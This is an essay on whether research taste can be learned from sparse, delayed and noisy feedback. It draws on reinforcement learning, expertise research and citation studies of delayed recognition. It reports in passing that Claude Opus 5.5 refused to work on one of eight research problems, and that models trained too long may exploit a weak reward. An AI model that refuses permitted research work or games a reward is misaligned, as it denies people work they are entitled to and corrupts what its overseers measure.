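# Learning Research Taste from Sparse, Delayed and Noisy Feedback

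## The argument that research gives too little feedback to learn from

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to choose problems, directions and experiments when no rule gives the answer. It covers large choices, such as which question to spend the next three years on, and small ones, such as which experiment to run tomorrow.

Writers often divide research taste into strategic and tactical taste. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in AI language models, draws its definition from the AI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, and compares strategic taste to picking a mountain and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it. Researchers use strategic taste to choose a problem or direction, and tactical taste to choose the next experiment within it and interpret the results. For example, an oncologist uses strategic taste when deciding to study why some tumours stop responding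 to a drug, and tactical taste when deciding to begin with three cell lines and a single dose.

These choices have very different horizons, meaning the time between a research choice and the outcome people judge it by. A researcher often finds out within a week that an experiment could not answer its question, but a poor choice of problem can look respectable for years.

How people acquire taste has become a practical question because AI companies are trying to automate AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in choosing goals. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods could close those gaps. If they could not, the result would match one scenario in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of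 an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In that scenario, AI takes over coding and running experiments, people still devise the research programmes, and the pace of the human work limits overall progress. Taste also helps a laboratory make better use of its compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), because researchers who pick the right experiments need fewer of them.

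The doubt about training comes from how reinforcement learning works. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If every attempt scores zero, training has nothing to reinforce. The method doesn't require example solutions, but the checker must be able to identify a correct one. In the variety that Verma (2026) covers in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to such training, the checker is a program, such as a test that runs the model's code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such automatic checks give a less noisy reward than human opinion does, though successes may be rare and the check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

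Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can check the answer. Progress is harder on tasks that have no reliable checker. For these tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because a model trained for longer may learn to exploit a weak reward. It is not obvious how a program could check whether someone picked a good research problem.

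Daniel Paleka applies this to research in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. A lab that wants AI with better ideas could in principle run reinforcement learning over the whole process, from idea to code to experiment to result. But measuring which ideas are good is hard, because "it requires sparse empirical outcomes that happen long after the idea is formulated." Paleka therefore puts taste among the things "we don't really know how to train for". Many parts of research do have clear rewards, though, such as turning instructions into code or spotting bugs, and a lab that automates those shortens the feedback loop for the people who still choose which ideas to pursue.

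### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. To improve a judgment, a learner needs informative feedback on earlier judgments.
2. Feedback on research directions is delayed, sparse, noisy, confounded and changing.
3. Feedback with those properties carries little information per year of work.
4. So a learner, human or machine, acquires taste in research directions slowly, if at all.

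Premise 1 is hard to dispute if "feedback" is broad enough to include anything a learner observes after a choice that carries information about how good the choice was, even a supervisor's raised eyebrow. Premise 2 is a set of factual claims, each of which could be truer in one field than in another. Premise 3 needs more care than it usually gets, because the properties impede learning mostly in combination. Delay alone postpones learning without removing information, so a learner with thousands of clean outcomes would eventually learn very well even if each arrived ten years late. Delay is more harmful when the field has changed by the time the outcome arrives. Similarly, chance variation is a much smaller problem for someone with a thousand cases than for someone with twelve.

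Feedback on the choice of a research topic can be delayed by years. A doctoral student who picks a topic in 2026 may not find out until around 2031 whether anyone built on the work, and will have chosen several more projects before then.

Feedback is sparse when there are few outcomes to learn from. A researcher who finishes three projects a year sees about a hundred outcomes in a career, whereas a model learning arithmetic can collect that many scored attempts in a morning.

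Noise is random variation in an outcome. If two teams try equally good ideas, one idea can look better because its training run started from lucky random numbers. Researchers could ask experts instead of waiting for results, but expert opinion is noisy too. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score model-written research proposals, and checked each researcher's preference between two proposals against the preferences of colleagues. At first they agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After researchers discussed their judgments with a partner, agreement was 49% across all confidence levels and 68% among judgments held with strong confidence. The improvement therefore came from selecting confident judgments, probably on easier pairs, rather than from discussion alone. Even the 68% figure measures only whether experts agree with each other,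 not whether the research would have succeeded.

Confounding occurs when something other than the value of the research systematically influences the outcome. A famous laboratory with a large computing budget may collect citations that an unknown group would not get for the same idea. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations as a proxy, an early measure that stands in for the long-term outcome, and concedes that this speed may reflect the authors' prestige or access to compute.

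What works in research also changes over time, a problem called nonstationarity. A researcher who learned from long experience that hand-written rules beat neural networks at recognising images was right until computers became fast enough.

### How many projects it takes to tell a good bet from a better one

A numerical example shows why sparse feedback is more than a mild inconvenience. Suppose a researcher works on two kinds of problem, and projects succeed 10% of the time on the first kind and 15% on the second. The difference matters because moving all the effort spent on the first kind to the second would produce 50% more successes from that effort. How many projects would the researcher have to finish before the difference showed?

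Medical statisticians face the same question when they plan a trial, and Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard approximate formula. It requires two conventions. A significance level of 5% means that a learner comparing two equally good kinds would wrongly see a difference only one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that a learner would detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the success rates and p̄ for their average, the number of projects needed of each kind is

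n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two conventions. With p₁ = 0.10, p₂ = 0.15 and p̄ = 0.125, this comes to (0.917 + 0.393)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 686. The researcher needs 686 projects of each kind, 1,372 in all. At three a year that takes more than 450 years.

The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two success rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of projects needed. Larger gaps need far fewer projects, but telling a 10% success rate from a 30% one still takes about 62 projects of each kind. At three projects a year in total, that is 41 years, so a researcher may learn only one such lesson reliably in a long career.

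A fair objection is that researchers choosing their next project don't have to meet the standards of a drug trial, and can sensibly act on weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher completes thirty projects in a decade, fifteen of each kind, with the original success rates of 10% and 15%. The better kind will have more successes about 55% of the time, the two will tie about 21% of the time, and the worse kind will have more the remaining 24%. A researcher who picks the kind with more successes, and tosses a coin if they tie, will be right about two times in three, which is some learning but not much for ten years of work.

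A project also teaches more than whether it succeeded. One that fails for a reason the researcher understands may teach as much as several unexplained failures, so 450 years is an overestimate for anyone who pays attention to why things went wrong. In other ways, the example makes learning look easier than it is, because it assumes that every outcome is known on the day the project ends, that success rates stay constant for centuries, and that only the kind of problem affects the result.

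### Why more cases cure noise and leave confounding alone

Without the last of those assumptions, some error remains however many outcomes a researcher collects. We can treat the measured outcome of a project as the sum of the value of the idea, a bias from circumstances, and chance. Averaging over many projects shrinks the chance part in proportion to the square root of their number, so four times as many projects halve it. Averaging does not reduce the bias if it leans the same way each time.

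An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two kinds of idea are equally good, and rich laboratories succeed with 17.5% of their projects and poor ones with 7.5%, whichever kind they try. The first kind is fashionable among rich laboratories, so they run three quarters of the projects on it but only one quarter of the projects on the second. The fashionable kind will then show a success rate of 15% and the unfashionable kind 10%. These are the rates from the earlier example, so someone who gathered 686 projects of each kind would most likely report a statistically significant difference in the value of the ideas, although they are equally good. Gathering ten times as many projects would only make that person more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

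Medicine deals with confounding by assigning patients to treatments at random, but funders do not usually assign research ideas to laboratories that way. Where randomization is impossible, as Hickey and colleagues explain, analysts have to adjust for the confounding variables, even in patient registries so large that sample size is not a concern. Adjustment works only for influences that have been recorded, and a reputation for cleverness is harder to record than a computing budget.

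Asking more people, or more copies of the same AI model, for their opinion of research soon stops helping, because their errors are correlated. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that adding up evidence would be straightforward if each piece were independent, but that research outputs share assumptions and methods, human researchers share biases, and copies of one AI model share their training. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a million judges is no more precise than the average of five independent ones.

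### The main replies

Machine learning may escape much of this, because its experiments are fast and a laboratory can run many of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute of the best human experts to reach the same results on seven AI research problems (it refused to work on an eighth). However, scoring typically took under ten minutes and the test gave every participant the problem, so the result is evidence about tactical taste but hardly any about strategic taste. Feedback is also slower in some parts of the field than in others. Bowkis and colleagues contrast research on making AI more capable, where developers can train a model, test it and try again, with research on making it safe, where the outcome that matters is whether a deployed model misbehaves and waiting to find out is unsafe.

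Another reply is that a learner can use proxies instead of waiting for the eventual outcome, if early citations, reviewers' scores or small training runs predict that outcome well enough.

Records of past research supply many cases to learn from. A thousand researchers who each do three projects a year complete 1,372 projects in under six months, and an AI system can read about all of them, which no person can. This solves the problem of sparsity and, up to a point, noise. It doesn't reduce confounding, and the record is also biased, since *TastyBench* had only published papers to learn from, whose experiments had mostly worked.

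AI systems may also acquire taste through general progress, without anyone first solving the feedback problem. Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then gain, like explaining why a joke is funny. The comparison is a little loose, because any reader can tell at once whether the explanation of a joke is right. Results so far are mixed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found, across more than 90,000 proposals, that AI agents fell well short of human research communities, mainly in turning directions into concrete approaches rather than in finding directions. This is some evidence against the simple view that strategy is the hard part, although the study judged agents against what communities went on to pursue, which may not have been what was most worth pursuing.

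Finally, humans also get little feedback on their research, yet some of them seem to acquire excellent taste. If they do, either the feedback is more informative than this argument implies or people get their taste from somewhere else, perhaps from mentors. But a good record is weaker evidence of taste than it looks. If a thousand researchers had identical taste and each had a 10% chance of success on every project, they would average three successes after thirty projects, but about 26 of them would have seven or more by luck alone.

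## When experience produces reliable intuition

Psychologists have studied why long experience makes people expert in some jobs but only confident in others. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, discusses both cases. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and other skilled professionals, so they expected to disagree. Instead they agreed that the quality of an intuition depends largely on the environment in which the person learned it, and that the person's confidence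 is a poor guide to that quality.

### Regular cues and enough practice

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a pattern from memory. Reliable intuition therefore requires valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens afterwards. The person must also have the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

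Either condition can fail while the other holds. Burning buildings usually show signs before they collapse, and a fire commander can learn them, but hardly any commander has practised on a skyscraper whose supports have lost their heat shielding. Share prices lack such cues because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted a rise, so practice doesn't help.

Cues can be valid even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game, although good players lose many hands. Those players still find bets that pay on average. Choosing research directions may be similar, in that many choices fail but judgment can improve the odds somewhat.

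Choosing research ideas may also be a little like picking stocks. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how American football teams choose college players. Players picked early tend to have better careers, so the scouts can judge talent. But no team reliably picks better than the others, because they have all invested in good scouts. Researchers competing to find good ideas first have a similar problem. If every group can see that an idea is promising, several are probably working on it already. The remaining skill is to spot good ideas that others overlook, and the cues for that may be much weaker.

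### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments in 2001. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the action that caused it. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and Larrick and Feiler add that it may be delayed. Hogarth's example of a wicked environment was a New York physician in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. The predictions came true because the physician was carrying the infection from patient to patient on unwashed hands.

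*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the definition more exact by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. The paper's running example is a personnel manager who learns from past employees how well a test predicts job performance, then uses the test on new applicants. The right-hand column below adds a research counterpart to each of the paper's mismatches.

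| Mismatch | Personnel manager | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing from experience | Has no performance data on low scorers, because the firm never hired them | Reads published papers but never hears of the projects people abandoned |
| New cases cover only part of the old range | Doesn't notice that the strongest candidates have stopped applying | Doesn't notice that the field has run out of easy problems |
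| The choice itself changes the outcome | Gives the people the firm hires excellent mentors, which improves their work | Gives favourite ideas the best students and the most computing time |
| The cue has nothing to do with the outcome | Judges applicants by their looks | Judges ideas by how well someone presents them |

The distinction between kind and wicked environments is close to the earlier one between noise and confounding. Hogarth and colleagues point out that with enough noise, people may predict worse in a kind environment than in some wicked ones. A changing environment can also be kind if it changes in a pattern people can learn, as the seasons do.

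### Which professions develop expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that cognitive scientists and decision researchers had reached different conclusions about experts because they studied different kinds of work. The cognitive scientists, who reported that experts outperformed novices in nearly every way, had concentrated on fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. The decision researchers, who reported that experts made flawed decisions, had concentrated on fields such as clinical psychology, where the expert has to judge human behaviour.

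Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Tasks in the first group tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of opportunity for practice, good feedback and material that stays the same while the expert examines it.

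Physicists and mathematicians are in the better group, but solving a physics problem is a different task from deciding which problem in physics deserves three years of work. Choosing a problem is probably more like the work of admissions officers and personnel selectors, who also pick a few candidates from many, wait years for the results, and seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done.

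One weakness of this comparison is that researchers in the two traditions tended to judge experts by different standards. Those who admire experts often compare them with their colleagues, whereas sceptics often compare them with a statistical formula, which is a harder test. A clinician can predict better than a novice but worse than the formula. Some of the difference between the two lists may therefore come from how researchers measured performance.

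Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. So it makes little sense to ask whether scientists in general have good judgment.

### Why poor judgment can feel like skill

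In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people trust their own judgment so much even though research shows it to be poor. People usually act on their favourable judgments, so they see what happens to the options they chose and learn little about the others. Acting on a judgment can also improve the result, as when an employer gives better training to someone they think has promise.

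Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 40 would succeed with ordinary effort. The researcher has no skill at telling them apart and picks 20, so we should expect 8 to succeed. But people work harder on ideas they believe in. Suppose the extra effort rescues 4 of the 12 projects that would otherwise have failed. The researcher now has 12 successes in 20 attempts, a hit rate of 60%.

This could mislead even a careful researcher. Someone who knew that only 40% of such ideas normally succeed would see that 60% of the chosen ideas had succeeded and conclude that the choices had been good. Yet with the same effort, 48 of the 80 rejected ideas, also 60%, would have succeeded, because 32 would have succeeded anyway and the extra work would have rescued 16 more. Someone with worse than random taste, whose 20 picks included only 6 that would succeed without the extra work, would still have a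 success rate of about 53%.

A skilled researcher might also have a hit rate of 60%, by picking 12 ideas that needed no extra help. The success rate of the rejected ideas would distinguish the two researchers, but usually nobody collects that evidence. With ordinary effort, 35% of the ideas the skilled researcher rejected would succeed, compared with 40% for the researcher who chose at random.

A person's hit rate is weak evidence of judgment unless we also know what share of all options would succeed and what share the person chose. If 80% of projects in a field lead to a publication whatever their topic, someone who picks topics at random will succeed about four times out of five. And anyone with a little skill will have a higher hit rate if they choose only a few favourites than if they choose half the list.

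Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. He could test whether the tips reflect his judgment or his service by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. He may lose tips by doing so, and might reasonably prefer not to find out.

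Researchers would have to give up much more, spending years on ideas they think are bad. By the formula from the previous section, they would need about 62 projects of each kind, all done with the same effort, to tell a 60% success rate among ideas they favoured from a 35% rate among ideas they rejected. One person could not realistically do this, but a large funder could do it in a single round by funding some rejected proposals chosen at random.

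Selective feedback can also make people too pessimistic. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which someone avoids an option after one bad result and so never finds out whether the result was bad luck. People test overly favorable impressions more often, because they return to options they like. For example, a student whose first project in a topic fails may drop the topic for good. If the project had gone unusually well, the student would have tried again and perhaps discovered that the success was a fluke.

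*Living and Learning*, which describes two experiments with a recruitment task, proposes that people's beliefs follow the cases they experience, and that they cannot correct for the cases they never see, even when they chose which cases to see. Good statistics don't always correct people's impressions either. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of understanding each candidate was as strong as before.

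### Which research decisions give good feedback

Debugging is a fairly kind learning environment. A programmer changes a line, runs the test and learns within minutes whether the change worked, perhaps hundreds of times a month.

Designing experiments is a somewhat less kind learning environment. Researchers often know within days or weeks whether an experiment gave a clear answer, and they run enough of them to notice their habitual mistakes. But they don't see what a different experiment would have shown, and a result that looks clear can be wrong. Most researchers probably still get enough practice to become good at designing experiments.

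Choosing a research direction is wicked in most of the ways described above. Feedback is sparse and late, and it leaves out the rejected directions because most are never explored. The researcher also works hard to make the chosen direction succeed, which affects the result. Some parts of the choice get faster feedback than others. A team may discover after three months that the data it needs do not exist, so people can learn to judge feasibility fairly quickly. It is much harder to learn to judge whether the answer will matter to anyone.

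People who do both short-term tasks and long-term judgments may carry confidence from the first to the second. Kahneman noticed this in finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term tasks but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term judgments. A researcher whose experiments nearly always work has good reason to feel competent at running them, and may feel equally competent at choosing next year's problem.

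If the cues to a good research direction are weak, statistical methods may find more of them than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. A rule can pick up weak cues and applies them consistently. But building one requires many similar cases, a reliable measure of success, and a field stable enough to keep the rule from becoming obsolete, all of which research directions also lack.

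### Learning from a mentor

A student can get around the delay by describing two possible projects to an experienced mentor, who says within minutes which is better. In machine learning terms, the answer works like a label on a training example, and the student can collect many labels in the time it takes to finish one project.

Students can also learn more from each answer by predicting what the mentor will say before asking, examining any disagreement, and restating the mentor's reasoning to check that they have understood it. When a project ends, they can compare what happened with what they expected and work out whether the choice, the execution or luck was responsible. Judgment about individual experiments will still improve faster than judgment about whole projects, because the results come sooner.

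Larrick and Feiler's broader reason to expect teaching to work is that people don't have to learn everything from their own cases. Medical students study treatments that thousands of earlier researchers tested, then practise on patients while an experienced doctor watches. Teaching is still difficult because experts often cannot describe how they decide, and they may even become worse teachers as their skill grows. Interviewers can partly overcome these difficulties. By questioning the neonatal nurses about particular cases, researchers identified the signs the nurses were using, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Later researchers turned these signs into a training programme.

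Blood tests could confirm or refute the nurses' judgments, but a mentor's opinion of a research direction usually has no such check. The mentor learned in the same wicked environment as everyone else, with the same missing cases and habit of working hardest on favourite projects. For centuries doctors taught bloodletting to their students, who could have predicted their teachers' advice perfectly and still harmed their patients.

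Suppose a mentor picks the better of two projects 60% of the time. A student who learns to match the mentor's choice 90% of the time, with disagreements occurring at random, will be right 58% of the time. That is a quick improvement on guessing, but more lessons from the same mentor cannot take the student past 60%. A student who followed the majority of three such mentors would be right about 65% of the time if the mentors' errors were independent, but the gain could be close to nothing if all three trained in the same laboratory.

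The labels may be noisy too. Baig and colleagues initially found that the AI safety researchers they recruited agreed about research proposals only slightly more often than chance, so a student who changed mentors might have to relearn a good deal. Still, a supervisor who has overseen fifty projects has seen far more outcomes than a student, and can often explain why some projects failed. Students can check those explanations, which they cannot do with a bare verdict.

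### Telling skilled researchers from lucky ones

Some researchers seem to acquire taste. They repeatedly pick good problems, and colleagues seek their advice. But Kahneman and Klein warn that in an unpredictable environment some people will succeed by chance and come to believe in their own skill. Reputation does little to distinguish skilled people from lucky ones. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer may be eloquent and consistent while making predictions that have no connection with reality. They propose reproducible performance as the test of skill.

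The 26 or so researchers from the previous section who reached seven successes in thirty projects by luck alone would average three in their next thirty, like the rest of the thousand. If taste really differs, and half the researchers have a 5% chance of success on each project while the other half have 15%, about 77 would reach seven successes, nearly all from the better half. They would average about 4.5 in their next thirty. The successful group's results would fall in either case, so a famous researcher's weaker second decade does not prove that the first was luck. To tell luck from taste, we can check whether the group stays above average.

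A fair test of skill has to start with everyone who entered the field, including those who left after a few failures, because a list of today's leading scientists contains only survivors. It also has to account for the advantages of early success, such as money and good students, which could keep lucky researchers ahead even if they have no skill.

Asking researchers to judge other people's projects avoids much of this difficulty. Before the work begins, they could write down the probability that each project will succeed, including projects they would have turned down. Their own effort would not affect the results, and they could each make a hundred forecasts in the year it takes to finish three projects. Weather forecasters learn in much the same way, and in one study it rained 90% of the times they gave a 90% chance of rain. But they find out the next day, while a research forecast may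 take many years to check.

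## How long recognition can take

Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on heredity in peas in 1865. Biologists made little use of them until 1900, sixteen years after his death. If the value of research usually took that long to show, most researchers would never get the feedback they needed to improve their choices. People who study science have argued for decades about how unusual Mendel's case is.

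### From Mendel to sleeping beauties

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example is Oswald Avery's 1944 experiment showing that DNA carries hereditary traits from one bacterium to another. Geneticists knew about the result but could do little with it. Chemists had thought that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, and a molecule like that could hardly carry information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the units do not repeat this way. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published new evidence for DNA in 1952, geneticists accepted it almost at once.

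Stent did not think scientists were foolish to ignore premature claims, since some of those claims are probably false. His example from the time was the claim that an extract from a trained animal could transfer its memories to an untrained one, which experimenters had found hard to repeat. He also quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi. During the First World War, Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solids, which other scientists rejected for decades. He still believed that science needs a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted view.

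Eugene Garfield founded the Science Citation Index, which made it possible to count such cases instead of collecting anecdotes. The index recorded which later papers cited an earlier one, and therefore when people began to pay attention to it. Garfield introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 essay. Mir and Ausloos (2025) found in *Forsaking your own* that other people had cited that essay only 10 times by the end of 2004.

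Papers that receive few citations for years and then suddenly receive many are now commonly called "sleeping beauties", a name that comes from *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004). Van Raan evaluated research for a living, and scientists sometimes told him that their neglected papers were ahead of their time. He called this claim the "Mendel syndrome" and wanted to know how often it was true.

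### The beauty coefficient

Early studies had to choose how long a paper must sleep and how many citations it must then receive. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced these thresholds with a single number, the beauty coefficient B. Imagine a graph of the citations a paper receives each year, with a straight line from the year of publication to the year of its peak. B measures how far the paper stays below that line:

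B = Σ [(cₘ − c₀) × t ÷ m + c₀ − cₜ] ÷ max(1, cₜ), summed over t = 0, 1, …, m

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, m is the year of the peak, and cₘ is the number of citations in that year. The part in square brackets is the gap between the line and the paper's actual citations. Early citations reduce B sharply because this gap is divided by cₜ, or by 1 if the paper received no citations that year.

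Suppose a paper receives no citations in years 0 to 9 and ten in year 10. The line rises by one citation a year, so the gaps grow from 0 in year 0 to 9 in year 9 and sum to B = 45. If the same peak of ten comes in year 2, after no citations in years 0 and 1, the only nonzero gap is 5, in year 1, and B = 5. A paper that receives no citations in year 0, two in each of years 1 to 9 and ten in year 10 has B = 13.5.

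B depends on both the length of the delay and the height of the peak. If a paper has no citations before its peak, B = cₘ × (m − 1) ÷ 2, so a peak of 100 citations in year 10 and a peak of 10 citations in year 91 both give a B of 450. Ke and colleagues therefore dated the end of the delay with an awakening year, the year when the citation curve is farthest from the line.

They calculated B for 22.4 million papers from the sciences and social sciences, spanning more than a century. The 15 papers with the highest values took between 46 and 101 years after publication to awaken, with a median of 67. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, an origin of the statistical method called principal component analysis, awakened in 2002, after his death. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete awakened in 1994, when only Rosen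 was still alive.

A paper with few citations can still have been noticed. Niels Bohr published a reply to Einstein and his co-authors within months, and physicists argued about their paper for decades.

No natural gap in B separates sleeping beauties from other papers. In the physics journals, above a B of about 22, the number of papers with at least a given B falls to roughly two fifths each time that B doubles. The high values are greater than chance would produce. When Ke and colleagues shuffled citations among the physics papers at random, so that papers could still cite only earlier ones, no paper had a B above 30, whereas one real paper from 1951 has a B of 1,722.

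They also found that much of the delayed recognition came from other fields. About 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest B received at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. In 1977, for example, Wayne Zachary published a study of conflict in small groups that included a map of one group's friendships. Hardly anyone cited it until physicists began to study networks in the early 2000s and used the map to test methods for finding communities.

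### Why estimates of rarity differ

Garfield himself came to doubt that delayed recognition mattered much. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) reported that only 60 of about 450,000 papers from 1980 attracted little attention at first and later became highly cited. They concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

*Better late than never?* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003), the study behind the magazine article, shows how much the count depends on the definition. The article describes a quiet period of five years, but the figure of 60 comes from a three-year rule, and the five-year rule gives 16. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (Ye and Bornmann, 2016) applied looser conditions to natural science papers published in the same year as those in the 2003 study and found a rate several times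 higher.

| Study | Quiet period | Citations required later | Papers found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 1 citation in 3 years | At least 100 | 77 | 1.7 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 2 citations in 5 years | At least 100 | 29 | 0.6 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 1 citation in 3 years | At least 50, and 10 times the journal's average | 60 | 1.3 |
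| Glänzel and colleagues | At most 2 citations in 5 years | At least 50, and 10 times the journal's average | 16 | 0.4 |
| van Raan, papers from 1988 | At most 10 citations in 10 years | 21 to 30 in the next 4 years | 41 | 0.4 |
| Ye and Bornmann | At most 2 citations a year on average | More than 20 in 4 years around a late peak | 126 | 7.6 |

By the equation van Raan fitted to his data, doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of sleeping beauties by about 6.5, and doubling the citations required afterwards divides it by nearly 100. Because the thresholds matter this much, two careful people can easily disagree about whether a paper qualifies. Garfield's 1980 essay fails his own test for delayed recognition, because he cited it so often himself that it had 21 citations by 1990. Mir and Ausloos count it as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, which ignore self-citations.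 But it awakened with 20 citations in four years, one too few for the lowest group van Raan counted.

The continuous measure and the thresholds mostly describe the same facts. Sleeping beauties can be rare even though the distribution is continuous, just as people over two metres tall are rare even though height has no natural cut-off. Ke and colleagues wrote that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional", but 99% of the papers they studied have a B below about 33. The invented paper above, with ten citations after ten years with none, would be in the top 1%. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020) also point out in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* that B leaves the choice of threshold to the user.

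The rate of 1.3 in 10,000 is a share of all papers, most of which never become important. A person trying to develop taste needs to know what share of important papers were recognized late, which Glänzel and Garfield do not give. If one in 100 papers from 1980 eventually met the standard for "highly cited", the 60 late papers would be 1.3% of the 4,500 that met it. If only one in 1,000 met it, they would be 13%.

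Physics papers that are rarely cited for ten years seldom become well cited in the next ten. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, looked at 1,035,533 physics papers that had averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. In the next ten years, 389 of them, or about one in 2,700, averaged at least five citations a year. Only 41 averaged at least ten, 7 at least twenty, and none fifty. So without further evidence, a claim that a neglected paper is ahead of its time is probably wrong.

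These figures can't include valuable work that nobody has recognised yet. Ke and colleagues left out nearly 13 million papers that had no citations. Most are probably unimportant, but nobody can identify the exceptions from citation data until their citations rise.

Recognition may also be slower for the work that matters most. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), an analysis of 41 million articles, found that highly disruptive papers scored higher than highly novel ones on a sleeping beauty index, which measures delayed recognition. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the earlier work it drew on. Some of this link could come from how disruption is measured, because someone who cites a fifty-year-old paper seldom cites its even older references.

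### Theories that waited centuries for a decisive test

Some scientific theories have waited longer for recognition than any paper in these databases. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses several of them with the physicist Michael Nielsen in *Michael Nielsen – How science actually progresses* (2026). Patel argues that checking a theory by experiment can take decades or centuries, and that the evidence may favour the wrong theory in the meantime. He offers this as an argument against the idea that AI will be especially good at science because experiments can check its theories the way tests check code.

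In the third century BC, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see the shift because even the nearest stars are so far away that it is tiny. Friedrich Bessel published the first successful measurement in 1838, about 2,100 years after Aristarchus.

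When Copernicus revived the Sun-centred model in 1543, his system was no simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Patel says it was also less accurate, though modern recalculations suggest the two were about equally accurate. Either way, a judge who scored theories by their predictions would have had no reason to prefer Copernicus's.

William Prout suggested in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole number of hydrogen weights. Many measurements came close, but chlorine came out at about 35.5, and more careful work gave 35.46, which is still not close to a whole number. This is because chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but have different weights. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight of 35 and one quarter have 37, which averages to 35.5. Frederick Soddy introduced the concept of isotopes in 1913, and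 Francis Aston separated those of chlorine around 1919, so the explanation took about a century to arrive, rather than the 85 years Patel gives.

But useful feedback often arrived well before the decisive test. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's system could not produce. In the 1720s, more than a century before Bessel measured parallax, James Bradley found a different yearly shift in the stars that is also caused by the Earth's motion. Patel himself stresses that scientists accepted the Sun-centred system long before 1838. Nielsen thinks they did so partly because Newton could explain the planets, falling objects and the tides with one theory.

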